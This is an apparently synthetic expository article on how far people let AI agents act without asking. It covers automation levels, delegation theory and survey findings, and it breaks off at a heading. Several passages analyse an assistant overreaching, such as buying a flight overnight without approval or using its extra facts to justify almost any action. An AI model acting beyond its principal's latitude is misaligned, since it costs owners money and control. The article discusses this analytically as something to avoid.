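# Learning how far a person wants an AI agent to act without asking

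## Delegated latitude: what a person lets an agent do without asking

Delegated latitude is the furthest step a person would let an agent take on their behalf without asking first. Economists call this person the principal. The agent can be a human, such as a secretary or solicitor, or a program. The idea has become more urgent with AI agents, which connect a large language model to software tools and can therefore send a letter, place an order or make a transfer that a chatbot could only write about. Work on the subject is scattered across several fields. Engineers have graded the independence of machines since the 1970s, economists have studied why people delegate decisions, and security researchers have studied what a program should be able to access.

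An AI assistant might handle its owner's mail, diary, household purchases and bank account. It may decline a meeting without asking, but it must ask before making a £300 purchase and must never move her savings. She has written none of this down. If asked for her rules, she might list only those three, although she would probably know at once what she thought of a case they don't cover, such as a £300 train ticket on a day when the last seats are selling and her phone is off. The assistant needs to know what she would want before she has seen the case.

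### A function and a scale

Nobody has a single latitude that covers everything, so it helps to write latitude as a function. Let *p* be the principal, *d* the domain (an area of life or work, such as travel, health or personal finance) and *c* the circumstances. The circumstances include the proposed action, the sum at issue, the other people it touches, whether the principal is within reach, and which agent is acting and how well it has done so far. Then

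*L*(*p*, *d*, *c*) is the highest level at which *p* would be content for the agent to handle the matter, judging before the event and with the facts the agent has.

The levels form an ordered scale:

- Level 0, leave alone: the agent does nothing about the matter. The savings belong here.
- Level 1, suggest: the agent may propose something, and the owner does it herself if she likes the proposal.
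- Level 2, ask and then act: the agent prepares the step and takes it once she agrees, as with the £300 purchase.
- Level 3, act and report: the agent takes the step and tells her afterwards.
- Level 4, act silently: the agent takes the step and she need never hear of it. Declining a routine meeting is an example.

The line between levels 2 and 3 matters most. Up to level 2, the owner sees every matter before the agent acts, while from level 3 she hears of it afterwards or not at all. An agent overreaches when it acts alone where she would have wanted to be asked or would have refused. It over-asks when it checks with her about something she would have been content to let it do. Overreach can lose her money or a friendship, while over-asking takes up her attention and eventually defeats the purpose of having an assistant.

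Latitude in this sense is an upper limit, and the best level for the agent to work at may be lower. The levels are ordered by how much the agent decides alone, not by what the owner prefers. For example, someone who hates notifications may well prefer that the assistant decline a meeting without telling them, and still have a definite limit on which meetings it can decline.

Two features of the circumstances come up constantly: stakes, or how much the owner loses if the action is wrong, and reversibility, or how fully and easily she can undo it. Mistakenly declining a weekly team meeting has low stakes and is easy to reverse, since a short apology repairs it. A declined hospital appointment may take months to get back, so an owner who never wants to hear about the team meeting would still want to hear about the appointment.

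Scales of this kind began with research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control these vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. They focused mainly on supervisory control, in which a computer works semi-autonomously while a human operator gives it orders, watches it and takes over when necessary. They set out ten levels to describe how the human and the computer might divide a decision. The table lists each level beside the nearest level of latitude, using the shortened wording that later authors, including Sheridan, made standard.

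| Level of automation | What the computer does | Nearest level of latitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | Leave alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Suggest |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Suggest |
| 4 | Recommends one alternative | Suggest |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves | Ask and then act |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Between asking and reporting |
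| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Act and report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Act silently |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Act silently |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Act silently |

The sixth level has no exact equivalent on the shorter scale. If the owner reads "I will decline Thursday's meeting at noon unless you object" by noon, the assistant has in effect asked her first, and if she doesn't, it has acted and reported, so the level's place on that scale depends on how promptly she reads her messages. The last three levels differ in who controls what the owner learns. An assistant that keeps a full log she can open at any time is at level 8, and people who would accept that might not accept level 9, where the program chooses what to tell her.

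A single number per task is still too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can set the level of automation for each function separately. The owner of the savings, for example, may be happy for the assistant to read the balance every morning and work out that the account pays less interest than its rivals, all without telling her. She may also welcome a suggestion that she switch. The ban covers only the last function. In the notation above, the function is part of the circumstances, so reading a balance and moving it are separate actions with separate values of *L*.

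The split also shows a weakness in some arrangements that look cautious. Parasuraman and colleagues argued for careful choice on the grounds that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". If an owner approves each reply but lets the assistant silently decide which messages she sees, she still makes the final decision, but the assistant controls the information she bases it on.

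A level of automation on these engineering scales describes how a system works, which the designer fixes, whereas latitude describes what a particular person would accept, even if she has never encountered the system. The same scale can measure both, and a system's level can be well above or below what its user would accept.

### Latitude beside preference, trust and permission

A designer could easily substitute one of three similar notions for latitude: the owner's preference over outcomes, her trust in the agent's competence, and the technical permission the agent holds. In the savings account case, latitude differs from all three.

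The owner's latitude for moving savings is level 0. She would be appalled if the assistant transferred them without asking, even if she wanted the result, trusted the assistant to do it well, and had given it the necessary access. She might want her money in an account that pays a higher rate, which is a preference over outcomes because it ranks the states she might end up in. She might also believe that the assistant compares accounts better than she does, which is trust in its competence. And the assistant might have technical permission to make the transfer, because her bank issues one login for both reading and transferring.

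A person may also give an assistant latitude when she has no preference, when it makes mistakes, or when it lacks permission to act. She may let it choose between two brands of dishwasher tablet because she doesn't care which one it buys. She may let it keep filing newsletters, though she knows it misfiles one in ten, because a misfiled newsletter does no harm. And she may be content for it to decline meetings on her employer's calendar even though her employer has given it read-only access.

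Of these confusions, mistaking preference for latitude is probably the most tempting for people who build assistants, because shops and streaming services have long predicted what people like. An assistant may correctly predict that a person would choose the blue kettle and still not have her permission to buy it. At least one shopping experiment has tried to separate preference from latitude.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems through which users can set technical permissions for AI agents. It argues that a single rule for a whole product works badly because the right permissions depend on the user and the context, which is close to saying that they are a function of *p* and *c*. For example, a maker might block an agent from sending passport details to any website other than a recognised airline's. That rule is too strict for a customer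 who books through a small specialist agency, and too loose for one who never wants the details to leave the machine.

Michael and Roesner also tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, and two of their observations show that permissions can be narrower or broader than a user's latitude. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, every action that fell under a permissions policy needed the user's explicit approval, and they found no way to grant it in advance. Under this design, a user whose latitude for some of those actions is level 3 or 4 is asked too often. In ChatGPT's agent mode, where the model operates a remote browser, they could not define any permissions policy for the browser. The permission system therefore doesn't enforce the user's limits on what the agent does there, and keeping to them depends entirely on the agent's own restraint.

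The form of the controls also affects which preferences users can express. Several of the reviewed systems borrow the permission menu from mobile phones, with choices such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". Users can choose whether an action goes ahead, but not whether the agent acts silently or reports what it did, which they may care about a good deal. Other proposals accept structured rules or even whole programs as policies. These could express nearly any latitude function, if users could write theirs down.

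### Two hard cases

A definition that turns on what someone "would be content" with invites trouble, and two cases press on it from different sides.

Every year the assistant proposes a birthday present for each of the owner's eleven nieces and nephews. She has approved all 33 proposals over three years, usually within a minute, but she would still be annoyed if the assistant sent the next present without asking. The definition therefore places her at level 2. She wants to know what a niece has received before the niece calls to thank her, and she wants the chance to refuse even if she seldom uses it. She may also feel that a present she did not choose is hardly from her. Asking doesn't change which presents go out, and approvals are easy to count, but treating these facts as permission to send presents without asking would merge levels 2 and 3. The assistant may have to ask even when she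 is certain to approve, so a probability of approval equal to 1 is compatible with *L* = 2.

The other case concerns hindsight. An airline cancels the owner's flight at two in the morning, and the assistant spends £260 on a new one while she sleeps. If it had woken her, she would have refused and dropped the trip. She goes, the trip wins her a contract, and she is delighted that the assistant acted. The purchase was still overreach, because latitude is defined by her judgement before the event. Her delight shows how she ranks the outcomes after seeing one of them. The contract was luck, and she would have been outraged by the same purchase if the trip had been a waste. If she now tells the assistant to do the same again, she gives it more latitude from that day on, but the first purchase still counts as overreach.

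An assistant that keeps within the limit will miss some good trips, and its owner will never find out which ones. Judging by results can't guide the assistant at two in the morning, when there are no results yet, though people who judge agents that way will think the missed trips are a waste.

In a harder variant, the owner would have refused only because, half asleep, she had forgotten that the trip was for the contract, while the assistant had the correspondence in front of it. Under the definition, which covers what she would accept "with the facts that the agent has", the purchase was within bounds if she would have been content for the assistant to go ahead alone once reminded of the contract. This proviso seems right, since few people want an assistant to act on their mistake about the date of a meeting. It is also dangerous, because an agent that overestimates how far its extra facts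 would have changed her mind can use it to justify almost anything. It is safer to count only facts that she would recognise as settling the matter, and not arguments about what she ought to want. Even then, the boundary between reminding someone and overruling her will sometimes be unclear, however the definition is worded.

### Why anyone grants latitude

The owner delegates some decisions even though making them all herself would avoid these problems. Economists worked out the reasons for this by considering managers and their subordinates.

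The modern theory goes back to *On The Theory of Delegation* (Holmström, 1984). In the basic model, the agent learns something about the state of the world that the principal does not know. Their preferences over actions in each state differ, and the principal cannot use payments to align them. She can only choose which actions to permit. The agent then uses what it has learned to pick the permitted action it prefers.

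Suppose the right sum to spend on household repairs in a given month is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to £100, and only the assistant finds out which. Suppose too that the assistant prefers to spend £20 more than its owner would think right, and that her loss is the square of the gap between the right sum and the actual one. If she fixes a sum in advance, her best choice is £50, and her average loss is 100²/12, or about 833. If she lets the assistant choose, the gap is always £20 and her loss is 400. So she gains by delegating, even to an agent that is certain to overspend, because its knowledge reduces her loss by more than its overspending adds.

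She can do better still with a cap. Under a cap of *c* pounds the assistant spends £20 too much as long as the cap allows it, and exactly *c* otherwise. For caps between £20 and £100 the average loss is

[20²(*c* − 20) + (20³ + (100 − *c*)³)/3] / 100.

Setting the slope to zero gives (100 − *c*)² = 20², so the best cap is £80 and the loss is about 293. This cap reduces the assistant's overspending in expensive months but makes it spend too little in the most expensive ones, and the benefit outweighs the harm. As the lean grows, the best cap falls. With a lean of £50, the best cap is £50, so the assistant spends £50 every month and the owner does no better than if she had never delegated.

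In the household too, limits make sense even for an agent that always knows more than its principal, and they should tighten as its aims diverge from hers. The principal in this model has no information of her own about the state, so there would be no point in consulting her. But the owner of a real assistant often knows something the agent doesn't, such as that she plans to sell the flat, which makes a new boiler a poor idea. The model therefore explains spending limits well but does little to explain level 2, where the agent asks.

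*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) makes a distinction that spending limits don't capture, between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole assume that real authority depends on who has information, and that the information people have depends in turn on who holds formal authority. Giving an agent more real authority therefore encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. They list overload, lenient rules and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates.

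Overload is the main concern in the household. An owner may insist on approving every purchase and then receive forty requests a day, which she approves without reading. She holds the formal authority, but the assistant, which has compared the prices, holds the real authority. The arrangement is nominally "ask and then act", but in effect it is closer to "act and report" with the reports unread. The argument about initiative applies less well to an AI assistant. A human subordinate whose boss keeps overruling him may stop looking for good ideas, whereas a program has no obvious reason to stop. The owner's own effort does fall when she delegates, though, and if she never chooses an energy tariff she will soon have no idea what a good one looks like.

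Neither theory covers a principal who is unsure how far the agent's aims diverge from hers, which is the normal situation with AI systems. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) models this case. In the model, principal and agent both maximise expected utility and revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule. The principal is uncertain how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and what its reach is, meaning which decisions and options become available when the agent acts instead of her.

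Universal delegation means being willing to hand over any decision. By an earlier theorem, when the principal and agent share the same values, this is rational exactly when the principal totally trusts the agent. Write E(*X*) for the agent's expectation of a quantity *X*, and E_π for the principal's. Total trust requires that E_π[*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t* for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*. In other words, if the principal learns that the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*, she must come to expect the same. When their values may differ, the requirement is stronger. On learning what the agent believes and wants, she must come to share its ranking of actions wherever she has a strict ranking of her own. Hardly any agent, human or artificial, meets that standard.

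Handing over only one kind of decision takes far less. One of their examples is a bet on rain. The principal thinks that rain is as likely as not. The agent will put the chance at either 60 or 40 per cent. She thinks it is absurdly underconfident, and that rain is certain when it says 60 and impossible when it says 40. She would sometimes disagree with its choice of bet, but whatever the price of the bet, she does at least as well on average by letting the agent decide as by deciding for herself. The disagreement does no harm because the decisions are all of one kind.

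Better information is not always enough reason to delegate, as another of their examples shows. A box holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice may open it or walk away with nothing. Alone she always opens it, for an expected payoff of 2. Bob can find out one of the values that the box does not hold, but his payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal chance. He therefore sometimes opens a box that she would leave shut if she had his information, or leaves shut one that she would open. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should keep the decision. The margin is small, since her expected payoff is about 1.92 if Bob decides and 2 if she does. If Bob had the same information and shared her values, her expected payoff would be 2.33, so misalignment loses her slightly more than the information gains her.

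Greater reach can instead favour delegation. Now Alice and Bob think alike and want the same thing, but she has access to three boxes, while he has access to those three and two more, neither of which can produce a loss. If every available box is equally likely to come up, the expected payoff is about 0.67 if she acts herself and 1.90 if he acts for her. He could keep any fee smaller than the difference, which would make him slightly misaligned, and she would still gain by delegating. An assistant that can watch all night for a returned theatre ticket has this kind of reach. Reach also brings worse problems. A program that can pay bills straight from the inbox will have to decide at machine speed whether to pay forged invoices that the owner might have left unopened for a week.

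Herrmann and colleagues call the tolerable amount of misalignment "significant" in their abstract and "moderate" in their introduction. Their model can't produce a single figure because the answer depends on the mix of decisions ahead, but it does support setting latitude according to domain and circumstances. An owner who lets her assistant manage her diary but not her savings is roughly following this approach, even if she couldn't explain why.

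The support has limits. Herrmann and colleagues concede that their assumption of ideal rationality rarely holds in practice, least of all for neural networks, and offer their results as a benchmark. Their principal can also only hand a decision over or keep it. The model leaves out asking, suggesting and reporting, so an agent unsure of its latitude needs a separate rule for whether to act or ask. The model also cannot represent the aunt with the birthday presents, who cares about being consulted as well as about what the children get.

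### Evidence about latitude

In each of these theories, the principal's payoffs are given, but a household assistant has to find out what its owner would accept. A few terms describe the kinds of evidence it can use.

Stated preference is what a person says they want, such as the owner's remark that nobody should spend more than £100 without asking her. Revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's choices. If the owner has let a dozen purchases of £150 pass without comment, her conduct suggests a higher limit than the one she stated. The two often disagree, and neither is automatically right, since she may have meant what she said and failed to notice the purchases.

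Elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking questions or presenting cases. An assistant might ask its owner for a spending limit, or show her ten imaginary purchases and ask which ones it should make without checking with her.

A model of the owner's latitude can be tested on decisions held out from fitting. With 200 recorded decisions, one might fit the model to 150 and check whether it predicts the other 50. Accurate predictions on those 50 are better evidence than a close fit to the first 150, which a model could achieve by memorising them. The choice of what to record matters just as much. If all 200 decisions are approvals and refusals of requests, even a perfect score on the held-out 50 would not show whether she wanted the assistant to ask.

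## How latitude varies with the domain and the risk

The owner would probably say that her assistant may decline a meeting but must leave her savings alone because moving savings is riskier. That is reasonable, but "risk" here could mean at least four things, which don't always occur together.

### Four parts of risk

Besides stakes and reversibility, risk includes visibility and the probability of error. Visibility is how much of an action other people see. The probability of error is the chance that the assistant gets the action wrong by misreading a fact or misjudging what she wants.

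| Action | Probability of error | Stakes | Reversibility | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a £300 coat online, with returns allowed | High, since sizes vary | Moderate | Easy for a month | None |
| Lock £20,000 of savings into a one-year account | Low | High | Costly until the year is up | None |
| Reply to a friend whose father has died | Moderate | A friendship | Impossible once read | High |
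| Renew a £12-a-month subscription | Moderate | Low | Easy, if she notices | None |

Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its cost isn't enough to decide what the assistant may do. If one coat in three is wrong and posting it back costs £6, the average loss is £2 per order. If one savings transfer in 200 is a mistake and leaving the account early costs £400, the average loss is also £2. Yet many people would let an assistant order the coat, and far fewer would let it move the savings.

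Some of them may mind one large loss more than many small ones. But they also have a good reason to treat the two cases differently, because the owner can check the shop's returns policy but not the figure of one in 200. If the true figure is one in 20, she loses £20 on average on the transfer. She can't lose more than £6 on the coat, however badly the assistant judges sizes. A limit based on reversibility therefore still protects her if the assistant is less reliable than expected.

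A mistake that other people see can be harder to undo but is easier to discover. An apology may not restore a friend's opinion of her the way a refund restores her money, so she may want to approve the condolence message before it is sent. But if the message gets his father's name wrong, the friend will probably tell her the same evening, while an unwanted subscription can run for years because nobody sees it. She can easily cancel the subscription once she knows about it, so for actions like this, telling her afterwards may protect her almost as well as asking her first.

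*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) divides risk differently, into uncertainty, impact and accountability. Uncertainty and impact correspond roughly to probability of error and stakes. Accountability, meaning whether someone must answer for a failure, overlaps with visibility. The paper does not treat reversibility as a separate component.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. They then surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Respondents were also more willing to grant permissions when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2 per cent) or had a clearly bounded scope (81.3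 per cent). When the agent asked to delete something, 69.2 per cent were less willing to grant permission and 23.4 per cent would never grant it.

One interviewee kept backups and used Git, which stores earlier versions of files, so that mistakes could be undone, but still preferred to delete things personally. However, the survey had no separate question on reversibility. Deletion is usually both harmful and hard to undo, so it isn't possible to tell from the percentages whether people worry more about the harm or the difficulty of undoing it.

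Fit with the task mattered too, and 67.3 per cent were less willing to grant a request that didn't match what they had asked for. An unexpected request is a sign that the agent may have misunderstood, so an error is more likely even if the action itself is harmless. Fit may also help explain why 58.9 per cent of the practitioners would never let a coding agent see email or other personal information, whereas the owner has given her household assistant access to her whole mailbox. A coding agent seldom needs anyone's mail, so she isn't necessarily more willing to take risks than they are.

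Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. The broad pattern, with reading at one end and deletion and personal data at the other, is probably more reliable.

### Nine domains of life

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) offers the widest comparison across everyday life. Between April and July 2026, the researchers surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. They wrote five scenarios for each of nine domains, and each person rated one scenario per domain, chosen at random. The resulting 2,601 ratings let them compare the same people across domains.

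The main question was how much of the task respondents would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ran from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

| Domain | Mean desired automation (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household management | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace support | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
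| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

The domains rank roughly as one would expect, but the domain is a surprisingly weak predictor of any particular answer. Across all ratings, 16.0 per cent were "none", 17.7 per cent "a little", 25.6 per cent "a moderate amount", 25.8 per cent "a lot" and 15.0 per cent "the entire amount". These shares imply a variance of about 1.67, while the variance of the nine domain means is about 0.07, so differences between domains account for about 4 per cent of the variation in the answers. The rest comes from differences between people, differences between scenarios in the same domain, and the imprecision of answers on a five-point scale.

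The mean for personal finance is close to the middle of the scale, but 17.0 per cent of the answers gave the AI the entire task, the third-highest share of any domain, and 18.7 per cent gave it nothing, the second-highest. An assistant that started every new owner at the finance average would do less than the first group wants and overreach with the second.

Other surveys also find that many people prefer an intermediate level of delegation. *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) surveyed 272 participants about 23 everyday scenarios and found that partial delegation was the most frequent choice overall. Mihale-Wilson presents the work as exploratory, and "partial" can mean either letting the assistant only suggest flights or letting it book one after the person approves.

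For paid work, the largest survey is by Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. From January to May 2025, they collected ratings from 1,500 workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks from a US government database of jobs. Workers rated only tasks they knew, after considering how much they enjoyed each one and whether they feared losing their job. On 46.1 per cent of the tasks, the average worker leaned towards having an AI system do the whole task, but in arts, design and media the figure was only 17.1 per cent.

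Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much human collaboration with AI each task would need, on a scale from H1 (none) to H5 (essential). The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. They put the same question to 52 AI experts. The workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5 per cent of the tasks, and the two groups agreed on only 26.9 per cent. The experts were judging early 2025 systems, so the gap may well be wider now. What an agent can do is also a poor guide to what people want it to do, since the correlation between workers' wish for automation and experts' ratings of capability was only 0.17.

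### Trust, enjoyment and privacy

Lubars and Tan looked for the reasons behind such preferences before language-model agents existed. They assembled 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to breaking up with a partner, and gave about 1,000 online workers one task each. Half the workers imagined doing the task themselves, and the other half imagined asking someone else to do it. All of them chose among four arrangements, from no AI assistance to full automation, and rated the task on motivation, difficulty, risk and trust.

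Trust in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else. None of the three parts of risk correlated significantly with willingness to delegate once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests. That result is weaker than it sounds, because each task had only about five raters in each version, and a person who thinks a task is dangerous may express this by trusting the machine less. Even at 0.59, trust accounts for only about a third of the variation in willingness to delegate, so the latitude people give a machine can still differ considerably from their trust in it.

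On average, participants didn't prefer full automation for any of the 100 tasks. They disagreed with one another a good deal, most of all over tasks they imagined doing themselves. Cleaning the house was among the most contentious tasks.

Wheeler and colleagues could adjust for more. Their main model included demographic characteristics, experience of AI, the domain and the scenario, and allowed for the fact that each person gave several ratings. On the scale from 0 to 4, one extra point of trust in the AI went with 0.47 more desired automation. Four other associations also held after adjustment:

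- wanting the AI to lead when it works with a person (0.20 per point)
- having already used AI for the same task (0.16)
- expecting to save money (0.07 per point)
- worrying that life would become less fulfilling (−0.08 per point).

The survey's closest measures of stakes were respondents' ratings of how far a task affected their own long-term well-being or identity, or the well-being of people they cared about. These ratings predicted nothing further. Stakes may still matter, because the model had already accounted for differences between domains and scenarios, where much of the difference in stakes lies. The association with AI leadership is close to a restatement of the result, since a person who wants the AI to do most of a task will often want it to lead.

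The finding about fulfilment is unrelated to any of the four parts of risk. In the survey by Lubars and Tan, people thought failure would be less serious when reading a bedtime story to their child than when scheduling an important business meeting, yet they wanted much more control over the story. Just five people rated each task, so this is only an illustration, but Shao and colleagues found the same tendency across hundreds of tasks. The more workers enjoyed a task, the less they wanted to automate it (correlation −0.28). Likewise, an agent that estimated latitude from risk alone would conclude that it could handle birthday presents without asking the aunt who wants to approve every one.

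Concern about personal data was highest in finance and mental health, at 3.32 on a five-point scale in each, and lowest in learning, at 2.34. But after adjustment, this concern had almost no association with desired automation. The estimate was 0.003, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.036 to 0.043, which is consistent with only a small direct association in either direction.

The model holds trust constant, so this result doesn't show that people will hand over data whenever the service is good enough. If worry about data makes people trust an agent less, and lower trust makes them delegate less, holding trust constant removes that effect from the estimate. How much automation people want is also a poor guide to which information they will share. Someone may want an assistant to run the whole household budget and still refuse to let it see her payslip.

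### Doing the work and having the final say

Wheeler and colleagues argue that a single scale of automation is too crude. They distinguish execution (how much of the task the AI carries out), collaboration (how far the person stays involved), leadership (who directs the work) and authority (who approves, overrides or makes the final decision). They conclude that people want to set each of these separately. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find and coordinate times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". This respondent delegated nearly all of the execution but kept the final authority, which corresponds to level 2 on the scale of latitude.

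The distinction is useful, but the evidence that people in general want four separate controls is weaker. It rests partly on the adjusted model, in which collaboration had no association with desired automation. For that result, respondents rated how much collaboration the task would need, and someone may think a task needs her help without wanting to give it. The survey had no rating question on authority.

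Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted some automation to describe in their own words how the AI should do the task, and classified 2,156 answers. About two-thirds (66.2 per cent) asked for help or suggestions, 48.0 per cent asked the AI to carry something out, and 25.6 per cent asked for both. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for themselves. The others may also have wanted the final say, since nobody had asked them about it and many may have taken it for granted. An assistant therefore can't rely on people to mention their limits when they describe what they want done.

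The kind of help people wanted differed clearly between tasks. Requests for the AI to act made up 76.8 per cent of answers about scheduling appointments, while requests for support or collaboration made up 91.9 per cent of answers about emotional distress. A person who wants less automation in one domain may therefore want a different kind of help there, which a single slider from "less" to "more" could not capture.

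### Is caution one trait or many?

A household assistant has one owner, so population averages are only a starting point. Suppose the assistant has booked its owner's trips for a year and knows how much it may do without asking her when it books travel. If caution is a single trait, the assistant has also learned something about how much it may do with her money without asking.

A simple model makes the question precise. Write a person's latitude in a domain as

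ℓ(*p*, *d*) = *m*(*d*) + *g*(*p*) + *s*(*p*, *d*),

where *m* is the average for the domain, *g* is how much more latitude this person gives than others in every domain, and *s* is what is peculiar to this person in this domain. If *g* and *s* are independent and vary equally across domains, the correlation between any two domains is Var(*g*) / (Var(*g*) + Var(*s*)). A general trait makes *g* large, so that travel is informative about finance. If caution is specific to domains, *s* dominates and the travel record says little.

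Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for latitude on a large scale, but psychologists have argued over the same question about willingness to take risks. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked 560 American undergraduates about 101 risky activities in five domains: financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social. The students rated how likely they were to do each activity, such as co-signing a car loan for a friend or bungee jumping, and separately how risky it seemed.

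Few students were consistently bold or consistently cautious. After Weber and colleagues cut the list to ten activities per domain, the scores for different domains had an average correlation of 0.44. A statistical analysis that grouped behaviours whose scores were correlated found six factors, with a lower average correlation of 0.23. Financial gambling and investment were separate factors, so even "finance" may be too broad a domain.

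Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, later shortened the scale and found that risk taking varied seven times as much across items within a person as it did between people. This supports the domain-specific account, but less strongly than the ratio suggests. Nearly everyone finds some activities more tempting than others, which adds to the variation within each person without showing that people differ in where they are cautious.

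Frey and colleagues (2017) came to a different view by combining many more measures. Their 39 measures included questionnaires about attitudes, reports of how often people took risks, and behavioural tasks. Individual measures agreed poorly with one another. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, which summarises the results, reports average correlations of 0.08 to 0.20 within each type of measure and 0.03 to 0.13 across types.

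But the measures also had something in common. Frey and colleagues fitted a bifactor model, which has one general factor for all the measures and specific factors for groups of them. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that the general factor captured 61 per cent of the explained variance, and that seven specific factors covered areas such as health, finance, recreation and traffic. When 109 people were tested again six months later, their scores on the general factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores. The 61 per cent is a share of the variance the model explains, not of all the differences between people, so it doesn't mean that the general factor predicts most of what someone will do.

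The two findings are more compatible than they look. When Weber and colleagues retested 121 of their students after a month, financial scores from the two tests correlated at only 0.44, compared with 0.80 for recreational scores. A score this unreliable can't correlate strongly with other measures, so some of the apparent difference between domains is noise. Combining 39 measures averages out much of that noise and makes a common factor easier to see.

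Both accounts lead to much the same advice for the assistant that knows only how much latitude its owner allows with travel. If the higher correlation from Weber and colleagues, 0.44, holds for latitude, an owner one standard deviation more generous than average with travel would be, on the best guess, 0.44 standard deviations more generous than average with money. The uncertainty about her latitude with money would fall by only a tenth, because √(1 − 0.44²) is about 0.90. With a correlation of 0.23, it would fall by less than 3 per cent. This might justify a slightly different first guess about her latitude with money, but it would hardly justify transferring money without asking.

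The accounts give different predictions when the assistant knows her in many domains. If every pair of domains has a correlation of 0.44, her average over four of them has a correlation of 0.58 with a fifth, compared with 0.35 if every pair has a correlation of 0.23. So the more a person's caution carries over between domains, the more an assistant gains by pooling what it has learned from mail, diary, travel and shopping before it acts on the bank account. If caution is mostly specific to each domain, a few decisions about money would be more useful than a long record of everything else.

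*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* of risk-preference measures, published in 2025, treats the dispute as unresolved and attributes much of the confusion to differences in measurement. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, a study from January 2026, compares a general scale with questions about particular domains as predictors of how often people take risks. An assistant has to predict something closer to that frequency than to a general attitude, so for now the domain-specific approach looks safer to build on.

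Weber and colleagues also offer an explanation that could help an assistant more than either correlation. They model the appeal of an option as

*a* × expected benefit + *b* × perceived risk + *c*,

where *b* is the person's attitude to risk as she perceives it. In their data, differences between domains came mainly from how much benefit and risk people saw, and less from changes in *b*. By this account, an owner who is relaxed about flights and strict about transfers may dislike risk equally in both cases but see more of it in a transfer. An assistant would then do better to learn how dangerous she thinks a transfer is than to carry over a general score for boldness.

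All of this assumes that latitude behaves like risk taking, which may be wrong. A bungee jumper may insist on approving every payment, while a cautious person may let an agent handle her bills because she fears missing a deadline, so that her caution increases the latitude she gives the agent.

### Limits of imagined cases

The surveys of delegation are all limited because respondents judge an agent they have never used on a hypothetical task. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits. In their main question, they also ask respondents to imagine an AI that can do the task completely, which largely removes the probability of error that the owner of a real assistant has to consider.

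The main questions also don't measure latitude directly. Wheeler and colleagues ask how much of a task the AI should do, and Shao and colleagues ask how much collaboration the task needs. Someone who answers "the entire amount" about booking a flight may expect to see the price before the assistant pays, or may not want to hear about the trip until the boarding pass arrives. The answer doesn't show whether the person wants to be asked first or only told afterward.

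The scenarios also differ in too many ways at once to show which part of risk matters. Wheeler and colleagues chose theirs to cover common activities, not to vary one property at a time, and collected fewer than 60 ratings per scenario on average. Supporting someone in distress differs from booking a trip in its stakes, in how reversible a mistake is and in how personal the task feels. To separate these factors, a researcher would have to show people the same purchase with and without a refund, or the same message addressed to a stranger and to a friend.

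The respondents were also unusually comfortable with the technology: 88.2 per cent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, and more than half used language models daily. Because the agent was imaginary, a respondent can ask to approve every payment without having to answer dozens of requests a day, or let the assistant pay her bills without asking and not consider that it might pay a forged invoice. A study would have to follow her while she uses a real agent to find out whether she would stand by either answer.

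## Tacit knowledge: what people know but cannot state

Even an owner who has used her assistant for a year may be unable to state her limits on what it should do without asking. She knows at once that she wants to hear about a dinner invitation from her old tutor before the assistant declines it, and that she needn't hear about one from her gym. But she would struggle to write a rule that separates the two and also sorts next month's invitations. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which a person uses in judging or acting but cannot fully state. If people's limits are tacit, asking about them may be a poor way to learn them.

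### Knowing more than one can tell

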